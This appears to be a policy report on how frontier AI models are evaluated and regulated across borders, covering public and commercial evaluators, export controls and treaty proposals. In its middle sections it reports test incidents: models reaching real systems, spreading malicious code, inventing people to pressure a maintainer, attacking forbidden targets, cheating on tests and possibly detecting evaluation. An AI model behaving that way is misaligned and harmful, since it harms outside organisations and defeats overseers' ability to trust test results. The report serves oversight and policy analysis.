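| CAISI | US government, about $10 million a year | Models before and after release | Agreement with the developer | Advise the developer and other federal agencies |
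| METR | Donors | Models and records, depending on the review | Separate agreement for each review | Publish |
| Irregular | The developers it tests for | Models it is hired to test | Commercial contract | Tell the client |

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers let it switch off the filters that normally stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, so it can measure what the model can do. The UK government says AISI works with companies to fix weaknesses before release. However, AISI cannot delay a release. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* noted in September 2025 that AISI had no statutory powers, and Parliament has given it none since.

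CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. CAISI cannot block a release either, but it is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government has more power over these companies than any other government. It used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026, so a bad test result from CAISI could lead another agency to compel a developer to act. No British official has comparable power over an American developer.

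METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company with about 35 employees, depends on developers for its income. ComplexDiscovery reports that investors valued Irregular at $450 million in 2025 and that its clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### One contractor, four developers

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had reached the internet or outside companies' systems during Irregular's tests. These cases are separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in OpenAI's own test environment.

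| Developer | Disclosed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Models reached the public internet |
| Meta | 5 August | A model exploited a weakness in another company's service |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini entered three companies' systems in May |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) places all three incidents in or around Irregular's test environment and attributes them to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems.

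Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). In Google's case, the link comes from Irregular, which attributed all four companies' breaches to a single issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* may oversimplify the problem by tracing it to a single test scenario, in which an invented company name happened to match a real web address. Anthropic describes three different scenarios, all with an open internet connection, but the matching name explains only one of its three incidents. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total, an omission that drew criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

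Four developers that use the same contractor do not provide four independent checks. They resemble the five regulators in the detection model, who all read the same report and together still detect only 20% of breaches.

Sharing a contractor also has the advantage that mistakes happen less often, although each one affects every developer. Suppose that any contractor has a 10% chance of leaving a test open to the internet by mistake. If four developers each hired a different contractor, the chance of at least one open test would be 34%, but the chance that all four were open would be only 1 in 10,000. If they shared one contractor, both chances would be 10%.

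When developers share an evaluator, a fix can also reach all of them. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It checked 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had entered real systems. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had previously noticed the open connection, nor had the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told the other developers concerned before the end of the month.

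The public had to wait much longer. On 7 August Irregular declined to say whether any more clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular wrote that it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements "out of respect for their respective processes". Waiting for customers is normal for a contractor, but a regulator investigating Anthropic's incidents would have wanted the list of affected clients at once. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois do not require contractors that test for developers to report incidents.

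Irregular seems to have kept its main customers. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue working with it, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*. The article also describes Irregular as one of the few specialists in advanced security tests of AI models, so a developer that dismissed it might have trouble finding a replacement.

### What a second evaluator can find

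OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with a system card, a developer's account of its own tests of a new model. In it, OpenAI said Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

AISI published a contrary result on 28 September, after running OpenAI's models through simulated security tests and counting how often they attacked software outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

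Both results could be correct, since a model may behave well on ordinary programming work and badly in a security exercise. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block this behaviour, and Astra may have recognised that the targets were simulated. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's summary would have expected the newer model to be more careful in AISI's test too. AISI tested Astra before its release but published the result 25 days after the rollout began.

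An outside evaluator can also compare rival companies' models under the same conditions, which a developer can rarely do with unreleased models. In July AISI reported that every model it had tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If a single developer had admitted this about its own models, competitors could have presented it as that company's problem.

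### Who checks the public evaluator

AISI had its own incident in the same month. It gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

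Unlike Irregular, AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, because real attackers have one. It had no real-time monitoring designed for this test. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, stopped the tests within about an hour and told the public a week later. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the instructions, so the challenge wrongly appeared unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task.

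AISI therefore discovered the incident, investigated it and decided what should change. Its ministers answer to Parliament, but they also have a reason to protect an institute they regard as a national success. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told The Indian Express that "AISI caught it and stopped it quickly." He did not mention that the agents had been active for up to three days by then.

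AISI suspended its riskiest cyber tests and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of its test design. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of the work, after help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), another government body.

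The changes seem to have worked in at least one later test. In a simulation that AISI reported on 1 December, a setup error again gave models more access than the researchers had intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This time AISI had switched off internet access, so the mistake affected only a fictional company.

Anthropic partially checked AISI's account by separately analysing Mythos 5's behaviour. Both organisations judged Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the models detected the tests, their good results are weak evidence of how they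 behave in real use.

AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), repeated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model seems to know it is in one.

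AISI also planned to have METR review the July incident. METR had already reported on OpenAI's breach, and Anthropic was discussing a review of its own incidents that would give METR all the transcripts and some access to the models. An outside review is better than none, but if one small non-profit reviews all three organisations, its blind spots will affect all three reviews.

### Evaluators inside the companies

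Irregular writes that it usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests before a release. An evaluator working inside the developer could have months, and could look at internal tests as well as finished models.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator with access to test records might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own staff did.

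Neither promise is legally binding, so a company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. The evaluators' effectiveness depends largely on who chooses and pays them, and on whether they can report a problem to a regulator without the company's consent. Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for a year may also come to see risks as the staff do, which is how inspectors usually lose their independence.

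### Britain's promised law

The UK has one of the best-equipped public evaluators, AISI, but no statute on frontier AI. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The government first planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. According to Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, it postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment, and promised a broader one.

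No broader bill had appeared by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation and a single regulator. That month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and restrict what developers would need to build it. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to make much progress after its second reading, scheduled for 13 November, because the government did not support it.

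Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a tipping point. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he had asked companies to be transparent, and that AISI was available to help with independent evaluation. He did not announce a requirement for companies to accept that help.

AISI published its next result the following day. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-defended simulated company network in every run, at a median cost of $168. OpenAI had released the model two weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards.

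OpenAI may be right about its safeguards, and the simulation had no security staff trying to stop the attack. But AISI has no legal power to make the company prove that the safeguards work. The NCSC told British organisations to reconsider their own defences, which leaves potential victims to protect themselves.

### What changes when access rests on law

A developer can refuse AISI access to a model without breaking British law, but the European Commission could fine it for refusing an evaluation under the AI Act. A legal right to access is most useful against companies that would never volunteer it, which may include those with the most to hide.

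A legal right of access also makes it easier for an evaluator to publish bad results. AISI depends on developers to give it their next models, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Its report on Astra suggests that it still publishes bad results, although outsiders cannot know which results it has kept private. The Commission would not need OpenAI's goodwill to get access again, and it could use a bad result to restrict the model's sale.

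Legal powers do not guarantee that anyone will run a test. By early December the Commission had sent only written questions about the 2026 incidents, while AISI had repeatedly tested OpenAI's newest models by agreement. Developers might also become less helpful if evaluators could use the results against them. Developers' engineers now help AISI test models without the usual filters, but under a statute their lawyers might insist on doing only the legal minimum. Britain could reduce this risk by keeping the agreements and compelling developers only when they refused, but it would still need enough leverage over an American company to make the threat credible.

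Compulsory testing could make shared failures more common. When Illinois' mandatory audits begin in 2028, every large developer covered by the law will need an auditor who understands frontier models. If only a few firms qualify, competing developers will have to hire the same ones.

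## Chinese and open-weight models: developers beyond a regulator's reach

Illinois' auditors will inspect only developers covered by the state's law, and judging by public estimates of training computation, the law covers none of the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) publish many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. If dividing authority among many countries leaves a regulatory gap, these companies and their models should be its clearest example.

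### Italy's order against DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. Millions of people downloaded the company's chatbot within days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked what DeepSeek did with Italians' personal data. According to the Garante (2025), DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

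The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the order bound only DeepSeek. Italians could still download R1's weights, under a licence that allowed commercial use, and run them on their own computers. In the same week, Microsoft and Amazon began to offer R1 from their data centres. American hosting companies have since done the same with newer Chinese models. Epoch AI lists versions of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu models that run on the servers of two such companies, Fireworks and Together.

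This gap matters less for privacy. The Garante was worried about data going to DeepSeek, which denied being subject to the law. A copy of R1 on a server in Milan sends nothing to DeepSeek, and the Garante can fine the Italian company that runs it. But running the model in Milan does not reduce the risk that it could help someone attack a hospital.

DeepSeek did cooperate with another Italian regulator. In December 2025 the competition authority closed an investigation after the company promised to warn users, in Italian, that its answers may be wrong, according to Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The choice of language suggests that DeepSeek now accepts that it does business in Italy. But the promise was easy to keep, so it is little evidence of how the company would respond to a harder demand.

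South Korea got a similar result. DeepSeek admitted neglecting some of the country's privacy rules, new downloads stopped in February 2025, and the service returned at the end of April. *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek* (2026), a Reuters summary published by Newsmax, shows that most other governments did less. Australia, Taiwan, the Czech Republic and the Netherlands restricted only their own officials' use, and a German regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

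### A ban through government purchasing

The US Department of Homeland Security went further in an order published on 20 October 2026. The order requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026). The department relied on a 2018 law on government supply-chain security.

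The clause on third-party products lets the department pressure American suppliers, which could lose federal contracts. But the order does not define "developed using". Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, said the phrase could cover software that somebody had merely tested with DeepSeek's help. Suppliers would then have to promise that nobody in their supply chain had ever used DeepSeek, which would be impossible to verify.

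The order also doesn't match its own reasons well. Most of the risks it lists come from sending data to servers in China, which an agency could avoid by running the model in the United States, but the ban applies wherever the model runs. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, so an agency could apparently switch to a model from Moonshot or Alibaba. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that American companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

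### Whether the frontier laws apply

The table uses Epoch's estimates for the latest model from each developer that has one.

| Developer and model | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Open weights | Above the EU's 10^25 | Above the US states' 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu GLM-4.7 (December 2025) | 4.4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
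| Moonshot Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | 1.5 × 10^25 (speculative) | No | Yes | No |

Epoch gives no estimate for several newer models, including GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6, so some of these developers may have since crossed the European threshold. To reach California's higher threshold, Moonshot would have needed about 17 times as much computation as it used for Kimi K2.5.

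The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP from some ordinary duties, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The Commission may have reason to do so, because a model can approach the capability of one that used much more computation. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, compared with 150 for GPT-5, although Epoch thinks OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation.

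SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models or foreign companies, and New York copied its definitions. If Chinese developers trained models with more than 10^26 operations, only those with annual revenue above $500 million would face penalties. Alibaba's revenue is far higher than that, but Zhipu's was only about $43 million in 2024.

### Companies and hosts within reach

A regulator can put pressure on a Chinese developer that does substantial business in its jurisdiction. Alibaba rents out cloud computing from data centres in Germany and sells to Europeans through its shopping site AliExpress. The Commission could threaten that business much as it could threaten Google's. DeepSeek has far less to lose in Europe, so it might leave a fine unpaid, as Clearview did.

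The Commission can also act against companies that use the models. Under its guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. This closes a legal gap, but the European company cannot document how a Chinese developer trained the model.

Sites that host models are easier to find than the people who use them. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, and a regulator could order it to remove a dangerous model. But everyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it, and copies would remain on Chinese sites such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Removal orders would work on businesses that want to stay legal, which is enough for most privacy and consumer rules, but they would barely affect a criminal who runs the model on a private computer.

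### China's own rules

Chinese developers have a regulator that can stop them, and in one respect it is stricter than any in the West. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued rules for generative AI that took effect in August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot able to influence opinion. California, by contrast, lets a developer release a model as soon as it has published the required documents.

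The assessment follows a technical standard that lists 31 risks, beginning with content that undermines the political system. The others include discrimination, unfair competition, violations of privacy and, for uses such as medicine, unreliable answers. A company must show, for example, that its model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

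The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can order a service to close, and the company's staff and servers are within its jurisdiction. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, many of which had skipped registration. Because registration comes before launch, most enforcement happens before the public sees a product, so a count of fines would understate the amount of enforcement.

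These rules leave out much of what the American frontier laws address. They cover services for the public in mainland China and exclude research and internal use, so an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment would be a violation only if it broke some other law. They also do not seem to cover a developer that posts weights online for people abroad. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control, help with weapons and the misuse of open models, but it is guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks but gives developers no specific duties.

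Chinese developers sometimes take precautions that no published rule requires. In August 2026, Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October, Epoch described GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so the restriction lasted about two months.

### How long a capability stays contained

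If American rules keep a dangerous capability behind a developer's safeguards, that protection lasts only until an open-weight model catches up. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was about three months. For cyber capabilities alone, its *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months as of October 2026.

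The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few networks.

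The gap had narrowed from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against inferring anything about capabilities other than hacking. It also doubts that the past gap can predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones suggest. Epoch's four-month gap would then be closer to seven or eight months. But the post notes that outside hosts may run the models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

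None of these figures measures how dangerous a model is in actual use. AISI's simulated networks had no security staff defending them. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The two agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses once someone had given it access to their networks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

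A criminal may still prefer a weaker open model to a stronger closed one, because a closed model's developer can monitor and ban users. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. One run of the network attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In October, Epoch used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

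Four to seven months is long enough for a software company to fix weaknesses that somebody reports to it. It is shorter than the year between Illinois' audits, and much shorter than the time most legislatures need to pass a law.

American policy may affect the length of the delay. US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). If distillation is an important reason Chinese models keep up, restricting access to a new American model would also slow the developers imitating it. But the accusation comes from a competitor's government, and nobody has published an estimate of how much distillation shortens the delay.

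### Chip controls

The United States cannot inspect DeepSeek, but it can restrict the chips that DeepSeek needs. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to chips made abroad with American technology, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Nvidia. A foreign company that breaks the rule can lose access to American technology, so Washington has leverage even over companies with no American office.

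Each extension of the controls was meant to close a loophole. In October 2023 the Commerce Department widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The department also required a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Those companies then rented chips instead, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

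Since 19 November 2026, data centres anywhere in the world have needed an American licence to rent Chinese companies computing power above a threshold, which The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 of them would take about seven months to train a model like Kimi K2.5 and more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The rule therefore leaves Chinese companies enough rented computing power for small projects but very little for a frontier model.

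According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask foreign data centres who owns their customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. This requirement makes private companies in Kuala Lumpur collect evidence for an American agency that has no right to investigate there.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that its controls did not cover renting out computing power, and had backed a bill that would give it authority over such rentals. The agency now maintains that its 2023 rule already barred them.

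Smuggling is the simplest way around the controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle estimate. The wide range reflects how little is known about the trade. Prosecutors have had some success against intermediaries in the United States. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 after he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, but prosecutors could not reach the buyers in China.

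The US government has also changed its policy on which chips can be sold to China. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip. The conditions included a 25% tariff, tests in the United States and a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Commerce Department cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but they held back after guidance from their own government, as Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May. By November about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter to October, then announced without explanation that it had stopped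 shipping them.

For much of 2026, Beijing was a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than Washington. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a government loses leverage over foreign buyers as they find substitutes for its suppliers' products.

The conditions on H200 sales did not require buyers to say how they test their models or whether they would report an incident. Chip controls can slow developers down, but so far the United States has not used them to make developers more careful. It could try to do so by offering licences to companies that accept inspections, though Beijing would have to let the inspectors in.

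### Whether strict rules drive developers abroad

Companies often warn that they will leave if regulation becomes too strict. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but retracted this within days. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that SB 1047, a California bill that was later vetoed, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. California's SB 53 was milder, so its first year does not fully test that warning, but OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco and investors put record sums into Californian AI companies.

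Elon Musk moved the headquarters of X from San Francisco to Texas, but he blamed a law about transgender pupils, and he had supported SB 1047.

Delayed and withheld releases are much better documented. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months after most of the world, because the Irish regulator had asked for more information about privacy. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-reading models from Europe. The licence denied rights to companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still find copies. Europeans lost legal access in these cases, but neither developer relocated, and both remained subject to European law for their other products.

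The nearest thing to a relocation is Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent using other companies' models. It moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, according to most accounts because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI and on access to chips and models. The move did not put Manus beyond China's reach. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began to review whether the sale complied with Chinese export controls.

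Developers have moved computation abroad more readily than they have moved their companies. Chinese developers rented chips in Malaysia to avoid an export control, but kept their headquarters and engineers in China. A developer could use a foreign data centre in the same way to avoid a safety rule that applied only where the chips are. SB 53 and the EU AI Act mostly avoid this problem because neither depends on where the developer trained the model.

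## Proposals for enforcement across borders

Californian or European officials would need another government's consent to inspect a data centre in Malaysia or a laboratory in Hangzhou, even if their own laws covered the developer. The table sets out four proposals for dealing with this problem. Governments could combine them.

| Proposal | Who must join | Who inspects | Cost of staying out | Likely way to fail |
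|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | The largest markets for AI and the suppliers of chips | An international body checks national regulators, which check companies | Lost trade in AI products and chips | A large country refuses to join |
| Mutual recognition | Any two authorities with similar rules | One authority or auditor, on behalf of the others | Separate audits and reports | Developers choose the most lenient authority |
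| Agreement between host countries | The United States, China and the main chip-making countries | Each government, or joint inspectors | Possibly, loss of access to chips | Rivalry between the members |
| Coordination among developers | Every developer near the frontier | Outside evaluators, if companies let them in | Bad publicity | One developer carries on |

### Certifying countries instead of companies

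*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries. The organization would set minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would continue to inspect the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell chips to those countries.

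In one version of the standards, countries would have to license any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, the company training it, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. That computation threshold is a hundredth of California's, and all four Chinese models that Epoch AI measured exceed it.

The organisation could mostly keep foreign inspectors out of laboratories by inspecting regulators. Countries with leading developers fear that inspectors would pass on secrets, as some International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors are believed to have done. A country without the staff to supervise a developer could ask the organisation to do it.

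A country that punishes another usually bears the cost while others share the benefit, as in the volunteer's dilemma. In the most original part of the proposal, Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that each member would already have them in its law. A government that wanted to spare an offender would then have to change its law and risk losing its own certificate.

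The same condition could make the system collapse. If a large market left, the remaining members would have to cut it off or abandon the rule, and the paper acknowledges that a few important departures might lead others to leave. The most obvious risk is that the United States stays out. Members would then have to block OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models their own companies use every day, and few governments would keep the block in place for long. The threat of being cut off would work much better against a small country with one ambitious start-up.

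Trager and colleagues also concede that software is harder to stop at a border than goods are, and their proposal covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, finds that exemptions for defence recur across its sample and that governments often leave their military rules unpublished. An outside inspector therefore can't tell whether a government has secret military rules or none. A country could keep its certificate while its armed forces trained a model that no civilian regulator had seen.

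The 2023 proposal called for a global summit, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments have since held AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India without creating such an organisation.

### What certification achieved in aviation and banking

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits countries' aviation regulators and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an airline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses countries against ICAO's standards and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if the country falls short.

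This pressure has changed countries' laws and how they supervise airlines. After ICAO publicly flagged serious safety concerns about Thailand in 2015, the Thai government set up a new aviation authority and required airlines to requalify for their operating certificates. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025. Mexico lost its top FAA rating in 2021, which stopped its airlines from adding flights to the United States. It changed its aviation law, strengthened its regulator and regained the rating in 2023.

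The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, has had more success getting countries to pass laws than getting them to enforce those laws. It rates both a country's laws and how well officials use them, and it puts countries with weak controls on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes foreign banks wary of doing business there. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to pass laws against terrorist financing. In 2022, the FATF reviewed its own record and found that the share of countries with satisfactory laws had risen from 36% to 76% in ten years. But while 52% had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, only 9% applied them effectively. Panama left the grey list in 2016, returned in 2019 and left again in 2023.

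Aviation probably did better because a crash is hard to hide, and because airlines that lose routes complain to their own government. Money launderers hide their activity, so a regulator that fails to detect it can look much like one in a country with no laundering. Frontier AI incidents are closer to money laundering in how hard they are to detect, since neither OpenAI nor Australia noticed the Medicare breach for 54 days. Inspectors could easily count a country's statutes and staff, but they would need something like a staged incident to learn whether its regulator would catch a real one.

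Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties with a trade component work best, but the study only partly supports their proposal. It found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those governing trade and finance were the exception. This does not show that trade penalties make a safety treaty work. However, the study also found that enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice with the potential to improve treaties in other fields.

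### One audit or report for several authorities

Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts another's audit, report or licence in place of its own. California, New York and Illinois already allow this for some federal rules. Two willing authorities can begin without a new organisation.

To share an incident report, two regulators have to agree on what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts and who may read the report. If one wants to hear about every theft of a model's weights and the other only about thefts that lead to injury, reports designed for the second will omit thefts that the first wants to know about. The simplest solution is a common form with the broader definition and the shorter deadline. Each regulator could still ask its own questions afterwards.

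Audits are harder to share because they assess different things. A regulator that accepted an Illinois audit in place of the assessment proposed in the FRONTIER Act would know whether the developer had followed its own framework, but not whether the framework was adequate. The two assessors would also need similar access to the company and similar independence from it. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are still voluntary, so many countries have no comparable audits to exchange yet.

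Countries can recognize one another's tests when the tests are reliable, as they do for electrical equipment. According to Trager and colleagues, the International Electrotechnical Commission has its testing bodies review one another and forbids countries to repeat a test. This makes sense for a plug, which should give the same result in any competent laboratory. But a second test of a frontier model can give a very different result, as AISI found with GPT-6 Astra, so a ban on repeat tests would remove useful evidence.

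The Boeing 737 MAX shows how recognition can spread one authority's mistake. Regulators around the world had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the aircraft, and the FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did, and the EU's regulator later carried out its own review before letting it fly again. These authorities had kept the power to act alone, and an agreement on AI audits should preserve that power too.

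Recognition also gives companies a reason to look for the weakest authority. Suppose that each of five authorities independently has a 10% chance of approving an inadequate safety framework. If a developer needed all five approvals, the framework would pass once in 100,000 attempts. If one approval were valid everywhere and the developer could apply to each authority in turn, the chance would be 41%. Real authorities make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller, but recognition would still favour the developer.

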